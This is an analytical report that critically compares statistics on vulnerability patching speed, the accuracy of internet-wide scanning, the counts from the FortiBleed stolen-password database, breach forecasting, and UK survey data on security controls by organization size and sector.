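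Moody's also measured how quickly the organizations it rates fix the listed flaws that ransomware gangs have used. The median over two years was about 59 days, according to SecureWorld's *Corporate Perimeter Hygiene Lags Behind AI Threats, Report Shows*. This is rather discouraging, because rated organizations tend to be large and have money to spend on security, and these flaws had the best-known consequences.

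### What scanners inside the network found

Qualys sells software that looks for flaws on an organization's own machines. Its *The Broken Physics of Remediation* analyzed more than a billion records from over 10,000 organizations between 2022 and 2025, each following one flaw on one machine. In 2025, 85% of the instances of critical KEV flaws were open on the day CISA listed the flaw. 63% were still open after a week, 33% after three weeks, and 12% after 90 days.

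In 2022, 56% of the critical instances were open after a week. Qualys treats the rise to 63% as proof that manual patching has reached its limit, a conclusion that suits a company selling automated patching. Its own figures for KEV flaws of every severity are less clear. They cover years that end in October:

| Year | Records | Open at day 7 | Open at day 28 | Open at day 364 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
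| 2021–22 | 68.7 million | 61.5% | 44.6% | 18.0% |
| 2022–23 | 120.8 million | 70.7% | 34.8% | 7.3% |
| 2023–24 | 295.8 million | 60.0% | 27.0% | 5.1% |
| 2024–25 | 527.3 million | 68.1% | 35.0% | 9.0% |

The latest year was worse than the one before at every point. But compared with the first year, only the first-week figure was worse, and the share still open after a year had halved. The first year is a poor baseline because the catalog had just launched. Without that year, the table shows one improvement followed by one setback, which is too little to establish a limit.

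Qualys attributes the bad year to the work growing faster than the capacity to do it. The number of records rose by 78%, while the median time from detection to fix stayed at 9 days. This explanation is plausible, but the median covers only the instances that owners had fixed. The share still open at the end of the observation period rose from 3.6% to 8.9%, so the median could leave out some of the slowing.

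### Did patching get worse in 2025?

The figures that journalists have repeated most come from Verizon's 2026 report, which covered more than 13,000 organizations. These organizations fully remediated 26% of their KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. They partly fixed another 58% and left 16% untouched (Blizine, 2026). The median time to a full fix was 43 days, up from 32 the year before.

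That comparison appears to mix two sets of flaws. In Verizon's 2025 report, the 32 days applied only to "edge device vulnerabilities", according to a passage quoted by ASIS, an association of security professionals. The 2025 median for all KEV flaws was 38 days, according to GreyNoise, which monitors internet attack traffic. The median for all KEV flaws therefore probably rose from 38 days to 43, an increase of 13% rather than 34%.

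The fall from 38% to 26% seems to compare the same thing in both years, because Fisher's *Postcards From the Edge* gives 38% as the 2025 report's figure for all KEV flaws and 53% for those in edge devices. This fall is also the more serious result. If organizations fully fixed only 26% of KEV flaws during the study, the median time to fix all of them cannot be 43 days. That median almost certainly covers only the flaws that organizations did fully fix.

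The median number of KEV flaws an organization had to fix also rose, from 11 to 16. As a rough guide, 38% of 11 and 26% of 16 are both about four flaws, so a typical organization may have fixed about the same number in both years and fallen behind only because it had more flaws to fix. This fits Qualys's explanation but isn't independent support for it, since Qualys supplied data to Verizon. Security Point Break reports Verizon's total as 527 million instances, up from 296 million, and Qualys's own report gives the same totals.

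Edge devices matter most to an outside attacker because strangers can connect to them. In the 2025 report, organizations completely fixed 54% of the KEV flaws in edge devices but left nearly a third untouched, the highest rate for any group of flaws that Verizon tracked. A company may have thousands of laptops but only one or two gateways, so patching a flaw in the gateways tends to be either complete or not started.

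### Why the figures disagree

| Source | Organizations | Clock starts at | What has to be fixed | Result for KEV flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualys, all severities | Over 10,000 that use its scanner | First detection on the machine | One flaw on one machine, fixed cases only | Median of 9 days |
| Qualys, critical flaws | The same | CISA's listing | One flaw on one machine | 63% open at day 7 |
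| Verizon | Over 13,000 | Detection | One flaw on every affected machine in the organization | 26% finished, median of 43 days |
| Edwards | 1.4 million visible from the internet | Bitsight's first detection | One flaw on every machine that Bitsight can see | Median of 174 days |

A single company could produce nearly all of these results. Suppose it has a listed flaw on 100 office machines and one public web server. It updates 90 of the office machines on day 9, the other ten on day 40 and the web server on day 170. The median for individual machines is 9 days, but the company takes 170 days to finish. An outside scanner would also find 170 days, because it can see only the web server. If the company never updates that server, it belongs with the 58% in Verizon's data that fixed a flaw only in part.

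An organization can update nearly all its machines and still rarely fix a flaw on every one of them. In the year to October 2025, organizations in Qualys's data closed 91% of KEV instances. If each machine had a 91% chance of being fixed, independently of the others, a flaw on 14 machines would be fixed on all of them only 27% of the time, which is close to Verizon's 26%. Real machines aren't independent, because one administrator may update a whole group at once, but Qualys's 91% and Verizon's 26% don't contradict each other.

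The starting date also causes confusion. runZero, another scanning company, quotes Verizon's report as saying that organizations at their best fix 30% to 40% of KEV instances in the first week "after detection". Qualys's curve shows 32% to 40% for the last two years, but measures from the date CISA lists the flaw. The quoted sentence probably describes the same curve but gives the wrong starting point.

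Averages and medians differ by even more. For 17 flaws in edge devices, Verizon gave a median of 32 days to fix, while Tenable's data showed an average of 209, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon's DBIR Reveals 34% Jump in Vulnerability Exploitation*. Very late fixes raise an average but barely move a median. For Spring4Shell, a 2022 flaw in a popular toolkit for building Java programs, Qualys found an average of 266 days, 5.4 times the median.

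The populations also differ. Organizations that pay for a scanner have decided to look for their flaws, which many of the 1.4 million in Bitsight's study have probably never done. Bitsight's sample is much closer to what a criminal scanning the internet would find. But its 2023 detections included many old flaws that prompt owners had fixed years before, which raises its median. Bitsight's 174 days is a better guide than 9 for estimating how many organizations are exposed, but it is probably too long for a newly listed flaw.

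### Does listing a flaw make owners fix it sooner?

Bitsight found that owners fixed listed flaws about 3.5 times as fast as others, with medians of 174 and 621 days, but some of that gap may come from which flaws CISA lists. It lists only flaws that have a remedy and that attackers have already used, and such attacks tend to bring news coverage and urgent messages from the maker. Listed flaws are also more severe. In Edwards's sample, nearly 60% of them were rated critical, compared with 30% of the others.

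Comparing flaws of the same severity shrinks the gap. Owners fixed critical flaws 2.6 times as fast if the flaws were in the catalog, and high-severity flaws 1.8 times as fast. For medium-severity flaws there was almost no difference. If a listing itself had a strong effect, the effect should have been clearest for medium-severity flaws, because that rating gives owners little other reason to hurry. But many organizations may check the catalog only after filtering flaws by severity, in which case a listing could speed up critical fixes and do nothing for the rest.

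Owners fixed listed flaws 2.5 times as fast if ransomware gangs had used them. CISA only began to publish which flaws these were in October 2023, near the end of the period Edwards studied, so most owners must have had some other reason to treat them as urgent. The difference in speed is about as large as the one between listed and unlisted critical flaws, so ordinary alarm about a dangerous flaw could account for much of the catalog's apparent effect.

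Some fixes clearly had nothing to do with the listing. In Qualys's data, owners had fixed 15% of the critical instances before CISA listed the flaws. Bitsight found that owners fixed flaws with a six-month deadline sooner than the general pattern would suggest. Those flaws had typically been public for two and a half years when CISA listed them, and any routine update would have removed them.

There is better evidence that the binding deadlines work. The same scanner tracked the same flaws in federal agencies and other organizations, and the agencies patched them on time considerably more often. Severity and publicity can't explain the difference because they were the same for both groups. The agencies may already have been quicker before 2021, and CISA also gives them scans and dashboards that show where the listed flaws are. Still, a binding order combined with that help probably speeds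 up patching.

To isolate the effect of a listing, researchers would have to track patching of the same flaw before and after CISA added it, and compare it with patching of similar exploited flaws that CISA had not added. Recorded Future's count suggests there are enough unlisted flaws to try this. Until then, it would be unwise to assume that ordinary companies will patch much sooner if CISA adds more flaws or adds them faster. Organizations that leave a listed flaw open for six months have already had a public warning that attackers use it, and CISA cannot order those outside the federal government to patch.

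## What can internet-wide scans tell us about an organization's defenses?

Anyone who scans the internet can find out which of an organization's systems accept connections from the public internet, and often what software those systems run. A scan can't show whether passwords are weak, how the internal network is arranged or whether anybody is watching the alerts. Organizations whose systems look neglected in a scan have more reported security incidents than others, but the great majority of these organizations have none in a given year.

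### From a probe to a named organization

A scanning company would need to take five steps before reporting that the manufacturer with 400 staff has a vulnerable VPN gateway.

A scan first looks for addresses that respond. IPv4, the older of the internet's two addressing systems, has about 4.3 billion addresses, each with 65,536 numbered ports on which programs can accept connections. ZMap, a free program released in 2013, sends a small packet to a chosen port on every address, in random order, and records the replies. It is fast because it keeps no record of what it has sent. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues found in *Ten Years of ZMap* (2024) that the program now produces about a third of all internet-wide scanning traffic. Most of that traffic comes from security companies and cloud providers, but attackers also use ZMap, and the makers of two botnets have built it into their malware.

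Many firewalls answer on behalf of the machines behind them, so a reply doesn't prove that a program is listening. To find out, the scanner has to try exchanging data. Censys, an internet-scanning company, first waits for the other side to send something. It then sends a message suited to the service that normally uses that port, followed by messages for other common services.

The third step is to work out the product and version. Censys compares details such as page titles with about 10,000 known patterns, and the login page of the manufacturer's gateway might show its maker and version number. Next, the scanner looks up that version in the list of published flaws. An attacker could try the exploit, but a company scanning other people's systems can't do that safely. Some flaws have a harmless test, which specialists usually have to build by hand.

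Finally, whoever runs the scan has to work out which organization uses each address. Regional registries record who holds each block of addresses, and certificates and domain names give further clues. If the manufacturer rents its connection from a telecoms company, the registry may list only the telecoms company.

A mistake at any step can make the report wrong. If each of the last four steps were right 95% of the time, and the mistakes were independent, the whole chain would be right 81% of the time.

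Most people who use scan data look it up in somebody else's database. Shodan, which opened in 2009, was the first well-known search engine for internet-connected devices. Shadowserver, a nonprofit, sends network owners free daily reports about problems on their own networks. The databases vary a great deal in quality. Durumeric, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Censys*, looked up 10,000 random addresses in five search engines and then tried to connect to every service listed there:

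| Search engine | Services listed | Share still online | Current services, without duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 794 million | 92% | 730 million |
| Shodan | 810 million | 68% | 550 million |
| Netlas | 877 million | 49% | 270 million |
| Fofa | 3.1 billion | 20% | 403 million |
| ZoomEye | 3.5 billion | 10% | 346 million |

The researchers all work for Censys, which probably influenced their choice of a test on which Censys did best. But that choice can't explain gaps this large. ZoomEye listed more than four times as many services as Censys but fewer than half as many real ones.

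### Errors that make defenses look worse than they are

An out-of-date scan record can show an unpatched gateway that the owner replaced last year. If a database kept services for months after they stopped responding, a researcher using it would also conclude that owners took months longer to fix their systems than they did. Censys deletes a service from its database 72 hours after the first failed connection.

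Scanners also misidentify services. Shodan listed 216,000 systems running CODESYS, software for industrial controllers, but Durumeric and colleagues could confirm only about 2,600 of them. Shodan had counted any service on one port as CODESYS if its reply contained the words "operating" and "system", and hundreds of thousands of ordinary web servers sent replies containing both words.

Some of the systems that scans find are decoys. Researchers set up honeypots, which imitate real systems, to see who connects to them. *LZR*, by Izhikevich, Teixeira and Durumeric (2021), describes tarpits, fake services meant to mislead scanners. A few such machines can badly distort a count. When the Censys team scanned a random sample across all ports, 0.2% of hosts responded on more than 20 ports with nearly identical "services", which outnumbered the real services until the team removed them.

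Another error comes from fixes that leave the version number unchanged. Debian's maintainers, for example, usually add a security fix to the version they already distribute instead of moving everyone to a new one. A server can then show a version on the vulnerable list even though its owner installed the fix the day it was released. Researchers can avoid this error by testing how the service behaves, as they did for Heartbleed, but many flaws can't be tested for safely.

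The same problem affects counts of unsupported software. Markatos and Smaragdakis found end-of-life versions on about 14% of internet-facing hosts. Some of those hosts were probably up to date, because Linux distributors sometimes keep fixing a version after its original developers have stopped. Counts of unsupported edge devices, such as firewalls and gateways, should be more reliable, because normally only the maker can write updates for them. Once support has ended for a model, recognizing the model is enough to identify the device as unsupported.

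### Errors that make defenses look better than they are

Only about 3% of web services use port 80, the standard port for unencrypted web traffic. Censys scans around 200 popular or important ports every day, but needs nine months to scan all 65,536 on every address, so it could miss a forgotten gateway on an unusual port for months. Durumeric and colleagues estimate that Censys has a record of 98% of the services on the ten most popular ports and 62% of those on all ports.

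Scans miss fewer services because of blocking. Some networks refuse connections from known scanners, but Durumeric and colleagues report in their ZMap paper that this hides less than 5% of services from a scanner at any one location. An organization that blocks Censys is no harder to attack, because an attacker can connect from a different address. A scan that sends only one probe to each address also misses about 2.7% of web servers.

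IPv6, the newer addressing system, has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ addresses, too many for anyone to scan them all, so Censys mostly checks the ones it learns about from domain names. It probably misses few organizations this way, since most services with an IPv6 address also have an IPv4 address.

Shared cloud addresses can make the count too high or too low. One address at a hosting company may serve hundreds of customers, and most web services respond only to requests that specify their name. Censys collects names from public certificate records and other sources, but it may revisit these sites only once a month. A researcher who assigns every flaw at a shared address to the hosting company will blame it for its customers' flaws and make those customers look safe.

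Internet-wide scans miss everything behind the firewall, which is by far their largest omission. A scan of the manufacturer might find a gateway, a mail server and a website, but it would miss the 400 laptops, the file servers and the machine that stores the domain administrator's credentials. Two companies with identical gateways look the same from outside, even if an intruder would need an hour to take over one and a month to take over the other.

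These errors can easily make a scan overcount a single flaw in a single product, but a scan almost certainly underestimates the share of organizations with at least one serious weakness. Bitsight's estimate that a third of organizations had a KEV flaw in 2023 is therefore probably too low.

The number of exposed systems usually falls after a flaw is publicized, but, as in the patching studies, it isn't always clear why a system no longer appears in scans. A fall is easier to interpret if somebody has talked to the owners. In October 2024, Censys found that anyone on the internet could operate control screens for water systems in 268 US towns and cities without logging in. The Environmental Protection Agency and state officials contacted the utilities, sometimes in person, and got more than 97% of the screens off the internet. Durumeric and colleagues describe the effect of most other notification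 campaigns, including their own, as very small. The agency's power to enforce rules may have helped in the water campaign.

### One database of stolen passwords, many counts

Fortinet is a large maker of firewalls, and its FortiGate devices combine a firewall with a VPN gateway. In June 2026, security researchers found a server that attackers had left open to the internet. It held a database of working passwords for FortiGate devices in 194 countries, and the incident became known as FortiBleed. Most published counts come from this one database, but they range from about 22,000 to 86,644.

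Part of the difference is timing. SecurityWeek's *FortiBleed* (2026) says that the threat intelligence company SOCRadar first reported more than 30,000 compromised devices and raised the figure to 86,644 within days. SOCRadar's *What Is FortiBleed?* says the attackers' database is still growing, and the company expects the figure to change again.

The rest of the difference comes mostly from what was counted. The 73,932 "systems" in Recorded Future's *FortiBleed Campaign Exposes Credentials for 73,932 FortiGate Systems* are web addresses of firewalls. CISA's figure of about 74,000 devices is probably the same number rounded. For *Inside the FortiBleed Dataset*, Cheek (2026) of the security company Flare analyzed a copy of the data that was already circulating. That copy had 46,799 hosts for which the attackers had confirmed at least one password, including 1,369 with internal addresses unreachable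 from the internet. After removing duplicates, Cheek had 27,274 distinct endpoints whose owners Flare could try to notify.

| Source | Unit | Count |
|---|---|---|
| SOCRadar | Devices | 86,644 |
| SOCRadar | Internet addresses | Over 80,000 |
| CISA | Devices | About 74,000 |
| Recorded Future | Web addresses of firewalls | 73,932 |
| Cheek | Hosts with a confirmed password | 46,799 |
| Cheek | Distinct endpoints | 27,274 |
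| Cheek | Domains | 24,678 |
| SOCRadar | Domains | 22,405 |

Domains are the closest of these units to organizations, and the domain count is about a quarter of the headline figure. It is still only a rough estimate of the number of organizations, because one organization can own several domains and some devices had no known domain.

All these counts are cumulative. The attackers checked each password when they added it, and the entry stayed in the database even if the owner changed the password the next day. A cumulative count can be far larger than the number of devices at risk on any one day. Suppose 1,000 gateways become vulnerable every week and owners take four weeks to fix them. A scan on any given day would find about 4,000 vulnerable gateways, while a list kept for a year would contain 52,000. Converting one figure into the other requires knowing when each device became vulnerable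 and when it was fixed. Shadowserver's *CRITICAL* (2026) warned network owners that the full period covered by a second batch of data from the attackers' server was unclear.

The total number of Fortinet firewalls is just as uncertain. SOCRadar repeats an estimate by the researcher Kevin Beaumont, based on Shodan data, that the attackers had passwords for about 75,000 devices, or half of all internet-facing Fortinet firewalls, which implies a total of about 150,000. But Cheek reports a live Shodan count of 388,628 and treats it as consistent with the estimate of half, although 75,000 is only 19% of that count. ThaiCERT's *FortiBleed Exposes Large-Scale Credential Spraying Campaign Targeting Fortinet VPNs Worldwide* (2026) reports that the attackers scanned more than 320,000 FortiGate VPN endpoints, which would make the share about 23%. If a third of Shodan's Fortinet records were out of date,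 as Censys estimated for Shodan as a whole, the share would be about 28%. The totals may differ because the search terms did. A fifth to just over a quarter is more plausible than half, but it is still a very large share of one company's customers to lose control of a firewall password.

Counting the organizations behind the devices is harder still. Cheek could estimate the size of 2,680 organizations in the data, and the most common sizes were 10 to 50 staff and fewer than ten. One Latin American telecoms carrier's domain was linked to 232 devices. Some may protect the carrier's own offices and others its customers, so the devices could represent one victim or more than 200.

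A scan that matched version numbers to known flaws would have missed nearly all of these devices. The attackers tried passwords from earlier leaks, so they didn't need a software flaw, and many of the devices were running fairly recent software. More than 2,500 of them had the same default password. An outside researcher can see that a login page is open to the internet but can't try passwords on it, so a fully updated gateway looks well defended even if its password leaked years ago.

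### Do visible weaknesses predict breaches?

Bitsight and FICO sell security ratings, which are meant to work like credit scores for computer security. Both companies use ZMap to collect data for their ratings, and their customers use the ratings to judge suppliers. Insurers also use scan data to set premiums. All of them assume that an organization that neglects the security outsiders can see is likely to neglect the rest of its security too.

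In a well-known test of this idea, *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, Liu, Sarabi and colleagues (2015) tried to forecast security incidents without the organizations' help. They used five signs of mismanagement, including website certificates that browsers don't trust and mail servers that forward anyone's messages. They also used daily lists of IP addresses that had sent spam, hosted phishing pages or scanned other networks, which often means a machine there is already infected. Including statistics derived from those lists and the size of each network, they had 258 measurements per organization.

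The researchers matched these measurements to more than 1,000 public reports of incidents between August 2013 and December 2014. They trained a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, on the earlier incidents and tested it on the later ones. It flagged 90% of the organizations that later had a reported incident and 10% of those that didn't. With a stricter threshold, the figures were 88% and 4%. For the largest set of incidents, the forecasts were about as accurate over a year as over a month.

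The length and frequency of an organization's bad periods, which reflect how it responds to trouble, contributed about twice as much to the forecast as the number of misbehaving addresses it had. This fits the evidence from patching that slowness is partly a lasting trait.

But most of the incidents were not takeovers. In the largest of the three collections of reports, 368 of 656 incidents were attacks on web applications. In the other two, more than a third of the incidents in the main categories were floods of traffic that knocked a site offline without anyone breaking in. Untrusted certificates were the most useful of the five signs, and Liu and colleagues suggest this was because so many of the incidents involved badly run websites. A study of ransomware might have found a different sign more useful.

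Attribution errors also affected the forecasts. When someone defaced the website of Mansfield, Ohio, the researchers had to count the city's hosting company as the victim, because the address belonged to the company. The method would have flagged four of the five most prominent breaches of 2014. It would have narrowly missed the fifth, at the retailer Target, where the attackers got in through a contractor whose weaknesses could not have been seen by scanning Target's own network.

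### Most flagged organizations have no reported breach

A false-positive rate of 10% sounds low, but there are far more organizations without incidents than with them. Liu and colleagues divided the internet's addresses among about 2.9 million owners, of which fewer than 1,000 had an incident in their data. If we round that up to 1,000 and apply the forecast to everyone, the result is:

| | Reported incident | No reported incident | Total |
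|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 289,900 | 290,800 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 2,609,100 | 2,609,200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 2,899,000 | 2,900,000 |

Only one in 323 flagged organizations has a reported incident, so 99.7% of the flags are false alarms. The stricter threshold improves this to one in 133. A flagged organization is still about 80 times as likely to have a reported incident as one that isn't flagged. An insurer with thousands of customers can make money from that difference, but it is much less informative for a company deciding whether to drop a single supplier.

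Many victims never report their incidents, so the true proportion of false alarms is lower. If 100,000 of these organizations had incidents and the forecast were equally accurate for them, it would flag 90,000 of them and 280,000 organizations that had no incident, so about three quarters of the flags would still be false alarms. Insurance claims could give a better record than news reports, since policyholders have to report a loss to get paid.

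### Do careless owners get infected more often?

If visible neglect predicts incidents, we might expect people who update late to have more infected computers. *Measuring Security Practices and How They Impact Security* (DeKoven, Randall and colleagues, 2019) used six months of network traffic from 15,291 laptops and desktops in university housing to determine which programs each computer ran, when it downloaded updates and whether it was communicating with an attacker's server. By that last test, 4.5% of the computers were compromised.

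Prompt updating made almost no difference to whether a computer was compromised. Compromised Windows computers downloaded updates an average of 2.6 days after release and clean ones after 2.5 days, with a median of zero days for both. Of the Windows computers with antivirus software, 7% were compromised, compared with 4% of those without it. Online behavior was a better predictor. Compromised computers contacted more sites, especially gaming sites, and 13% of the computers that used file-sharing networks were compromised, compared with 3% of the rest.

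Some owners updated their computers faster after a compromise, which partly explains why those computers appeared to update faster than clean ones. Among compromised computers with Chrome updates both before and after the compromise, the average delay fell from 18.9 days to 14.2, compared with 15.4 days for clean computers. The groups aren't strictly comparable, but a researcher who ignored the order of events could easily conclude that slow updating is safer.

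These results don't mean that organizations can leave their gateways unpatched. Nearly all the Windows computers in the comparison got their updates within days, so there was little difference in delay to study. The students probably infected their own computers through the sites they visited and the files they downloaded, whereas an attacker can break into a gateway while nobody is using it. DeKoven and colleagues also describe a study of more than 600,000 business computers in which unpatched ones were more likely to have been infected at some point. Another study, of 400,000 Windows computers, found that faster patching brings limited benefits if developers keep introducing new flaws.

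### Size and attacker interest

A large organization has more machines to misconfigure and more money to steal, and its break-ins are more likely to make the news. These differences could make visible flaws correlate with reported incidents even if the flaws played no part in the break-ins. Liu and colleagues compared their victims with randomly chosen owners of internet addresses, most of which were probably small and obscure. Network size alone predicted incidents better than all five signs of mismanagement did on their own. The five signs still added a lot of information when the model also had the other measurements, so size isn't the whole explanation. A more convincing test would compare organizations of the same size in the same industry.

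Attackers' choice of victims also distorts the results. The method did not use an organization's industry, although a bank is a more attractive target than a public library. A badly defended library that nobody has tried to attack counts as a false alarm in the table above, even though the forecast was right about its defenses. Breach records therefore understate how many organizations are weak, especially among those that attackers have had the least reason to target.

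Automation makes that choice matter less. The FortiBleed attackers tested passwords on hundreds of thousands of firewalls, and Cheek found that the compromised devices were spread across countries much as Fortinet's customers are, with no sign that the attackers had picked particular victims. Small firms with a neglected gateway have partly relied on being too unimportant to attack, which protects them less when an attempt takes almost no effort. If AI reduces that effort further, some of the 290,000 false alarms would become breaches. How many depends largely on what an intruder would find behind the gateway, which scans can't show.

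## How do defenses differ by size and sector?

Larger organizations have more security controls than smaller ones, but they also report more attacks. We know this mainly from surveys, which can cover what a scan misses, such as whether an organization monitors its internal network or has a plan for a break-in. But one person answers for each organization, and that person may not know the truth or may prefer not to admit it.

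### How the UK survey picks its businesses

The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) starts from a random sample, whereas many security surveys question a vendor's customers or whoever volunteers. Between August and December 2025, the research company Ipsos interviewed 2,112 businesses, 1,085 charities and 577 educational institutions, mostly by phone. Ipsos drew the businesses from a commercial database, called each one at least seven times unless it got a clear answer sooner, and asked to speak to the senior person most responsible for cyber security.

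Of UK businesses with employees, 81% are micro (one to nine staff), 16% are small (10 to 49), and only 3% are medium (50 to 249) or large (250 or more). A random sample of 2,112 would have included about 60 medium and large businesses, so Ipsos deliberately interviewed more of them, 296 medium and 155 large, and then reduced their weight in the overall figures to match their true share. The results for large businesses are still rough, because with 155 interviews a figure near 50% could easily be off by eight points.

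DSIT left out sole traders, businesses with no online presence and almost the entire public sector, so the results don't cover councils or public hospitals. Only 7% of the businesses Ipsos tried gave an interview, or 13% after removing ineligible and unusable records. That adjusted rate was 27% in the 2020 survey. DSIT warns that businesses with a serious incident may be less willing to take part, and that respondents may overstate their own security. Both problems would make defenses look better than they are.

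### Controls by size

| Control | Under 50 staff | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy to install security updates within 14 days | 33% | 56% | 73% |
| Any two-factor authentication | 46% | 79% | 90% |
| Backups, in the cloud or elsewhere | 88% | 95% | 90% |
| Security monitoring tools, or monitoring of users | 47% | 80% | 91% |
| Formal incident response plan | 24% | 57% | 76% |
| Controls in all five Cyber Essentials areas | 23% | 51% | 70% |

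The first column is an estimate based on DSIT's figures for all businesses. Since 97% of those businesses have fewer than 50 staff, removing the larger ones lowers each figure by about one percentage point at most.

Size makes almost no difference to backups, probably because they often come with a cloud subscription and run automatically. It makes a large difference to measures that take ongoing effort or planning. Staff training rises most steeply with size, from 14% of micro businesses to 33% of small, 54% of medium and 84% of large ones. Micro businesses are catching up on some measures. The share that requires two-factor authentication rose from 35% to 43% in a year. Small businesses declined on several measures, such as risk assessments (48% to 41%), and lost the gains they had reported the year before, though this rise and fall may be partly sampling noise.

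The figures for updates need the most care because they measure policies rather than installed patches. The Australian health agency described earlier had a four-week timetable and missed it for 70% of the tasks that could be judged. A large business with a 14-day policy and thousands of machines may well miss its deadlines too. Conversely, a five-person firm with no policy might be more up to date than that large business if its laptops update themselves overnight.

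Fewer businesses hold a Cyber Essentials certificate than report having the controls it covers. Among large businesses, 70% reported controls in all five areas of Cyber Essentials, 35% said they held the ordinary certificate and 12% said they held the "Plus" version, which includes an outside check. For all businesses, the figures were 24%, 5% and 2%. Many businesses without a certificate may never have applied for one. Even so, outsiders have checked very few of the defenses in the table.

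Survey respondents often don't know what security arrangements their organization has. In the British survey, 18% of businesses couldn't say whether they held a recognized security certificate, and 22% couldn't say whether they had cyber insurance, although Ipsos had asked for the person in charge of security. The National Cybersecurity Alliance, a nonprofit working with CISA, surveyed 1,000 leaders of small and medium-sized American businesses for its *2026 Small Business Cybersecurity Awareness & Practices Survey* (2026). More than half couldn't confirm that their business had a clean security record. Their businesses ranged from two people to a thousand employees, according to SecureWorld's *Survey Reveals the Top Cybersecurity Risks, Challenges for SMBs* (2026), which describes the respondents as overconfident about what their basic tools protect against. Overconfidence matters for the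 British table too, because a confident respondent will report a control that has stopped working.

### Why large businesses report more attacks

| Reported in the past 12 months | Micro | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any breach or attack | 42% | 46% | 65% | 69% |
| Any cyber crime | 17% | 24% | 41% | 48% |

Taken at face value, the first row would mean that the best-equipped businesses are the easiest to break into. The differences between micro and small businesses, and between medium and large ones, are within the margin of error, but the jump at around 50 staff is real.

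Most of the incidents reflected in the first row were not break-ins. Respondents were asked to include failed attacks. Of the businesses that reported anything, 88% reported phishing, in which staff receive fraudulent emails or land on fraudulent websites, and 51% reported nothing else. For their most disruptive incident, 72% said recovery took no time, and the median cost was £0. Of the affected businesses, 19% had any bad outcome, such as losing access to files, and DSIT found no difference in that share by size. If that share is the same for every size, about 8% of micro businesses and 13% of large ones had a bad outcome during the year.

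Large businesses also have more people to send a phishing email to. Suppose the typical micro business has four staff, each with the same independent chance of receiving an attack that the business notices. That chance would have to be about 13% per person per year to produce the reported 42%. At that rate, a business with 100 staff would almost certainly report at least one attack, but only 65% of medium businesses did, so head count alone could more than explain the gap. The assumption of independence is crude, and a large company's IT manager may not count emails that a filter caught. Still, these figures are not evidence that the average employee of a large business is easier to attack.

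Small businesses may also report fewer attacks because they detect fewer. Fewer than half of businesses with under 50 staff do any monitoring, and the department suggests that smaller organizations may be worse at identifying attacks. If an intruder copied a small firm's customer list and left, the theft would probably not appear in the survey.

Excluding phishing gives a better idea of serious intrusions, although the numbers become very small. Crimes other than phishing, such as hacking and ransomware, affected 3% of all businesses, 4% of medium ones and 6% of large ones. A year earlier, the figure for large businesses was 15%. Such a steep fall in a group of 155 businesses suggests that a single year's figure is unreliable. But large businesses were hit more often than the average business in both years, about four times as often in the earlier year and twice as often in the later one.

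### A share of breaches is not a rate

Ransomware statistics seem to contradict this, because they make small businesses look like the main victims. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found ransomware in 48% of breaches, up from 44% the year before. Of the known ransomware victims, 96% were small or medium-sized businesses, according to Smart Industry's *SMBs, manufacturers are the most vulnerable to cyberattacks, Verizon report finds*. In the previous year's report, ransomware was involved in 88% of breaches at small and medium-sized businesses and 39% of those at large enterprises, according to SQ Magazine.

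These figures don't measure the chance that a business will suffer a ransomware attack. Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk specialist who wrote an appendix to the full Verizon report, says it is a common mistake to read them that way. An attack enters the data only if it succeeded, somebody noticed it, the details were good enough and one of Verizon's contributors had access to them. Organizations that kept attackers out are missing, so the data doesn't include the total number of organizations needed to calculate that chance.

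An invented country shows how far the two measures can diverge:

| | Small and medium firms | Large firms |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Breaches in a year | 1,000 | 100 |
| Breaches with ransomware | 880 (88%) | 39 (39%) |
| Share of all ransomware victims | 96% | 4% |
| Firms hit by ransomware | 0.09% | 0.39% |

This country matches both the 88% to 39% split and the 96%, yet a large firm there is more than four times as likely to be hit. The British survey, which does include businesses that were not hit, also suggests that large firms are hit more often. Ransomware had targeted devices at 7% of large businesses, 3% of medium ones and 1% of all businesses, although these figures include failed attempts. About 9,000 businesses, or 0.6%, were victims of a ransomware crime in which the attackers demanded money.

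The high share of ransomware at small firms may also arise because they miss other attacks. Ransomware is obvious to the victim because files stop opening and a demand appears, but a firm without monitoring will tend to miss quiet data theft and so report only the ransomware. Verizon adds that ransomware may be overrepresented in its data in general, because so many samples are available.

A better way to compare hardness is to look only at organizations that ransomware gangs attacked and count how many stopped them. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* comes close to this. Organizations with 100 to 250 staff stopped the attack before encryption or extortion in 34% of cases, compared with 46% for those with 3,001 to 5,000. Being about 20 times bigger therefore seems to help, but not by much. Sophos sells security products, and attackers may send their more capable people after richer victims,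 which would hide some of the larger organizations' advantage. The survey also excludes organizations with fewer than 100 employees, which make up more than 97% of British businesses.

Attackers may not care much about an organization's size. The Cyber Readiness Institute's *2026 Verizon Cyber Report* quotes Verizon's view that many attacks on small firms are opportunistic, and depend less on the victim's industry or revenue than on whether it had leaked credentials or an unpatched edge device. The FortiBleed attackers chose their victims this way. If automation makes this approach easier, the gap in attack rates between small and large firms should narrow even if their defenses don't change.

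### Schools and universities

State-funded education is the sector with the best evidence, because DSIT surveys it separately. The results look odd at first:

| | Primary schools | Secondary schools | Further education colleges | Universities | Large businesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy to install updates within 14 days | 45% | 62% | 73% | 84% | 73% |
| Formal incident response plan | 73% | 77% | 79% | 92% | 76% |
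| Acted on all ten of the government's "10 Steps" | 14% | 23% | 33% | 45% | 30% |
| Breach or attack in past 12 months | 49% | 73% | 88% | 98% | 69% |

Ipsos interviewed only 33 colleges and 49 universities, so its figures could be off by up to 16 points for colleges and 12 for universities. Even allowing for that, universities claim at least as many controls as large businesses and report far more attacks. Of the colleges and universities that identified an attack, 49% had a bad outcome, compared with 19% of businesses. Attackers had used the accounts or systems of 23% of these institutions for illicit purposes.

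A university has to let thousands of people onto its network, many with their own laptops. About 20% of universities allow only devices they own onto their networks, compared with 66% of businesses. Among affected colleges and universities, 23% reported that their own students had accessed files or networks without permission. A control that would make a 300-person insurance office hard to attack may do much less on a campus.

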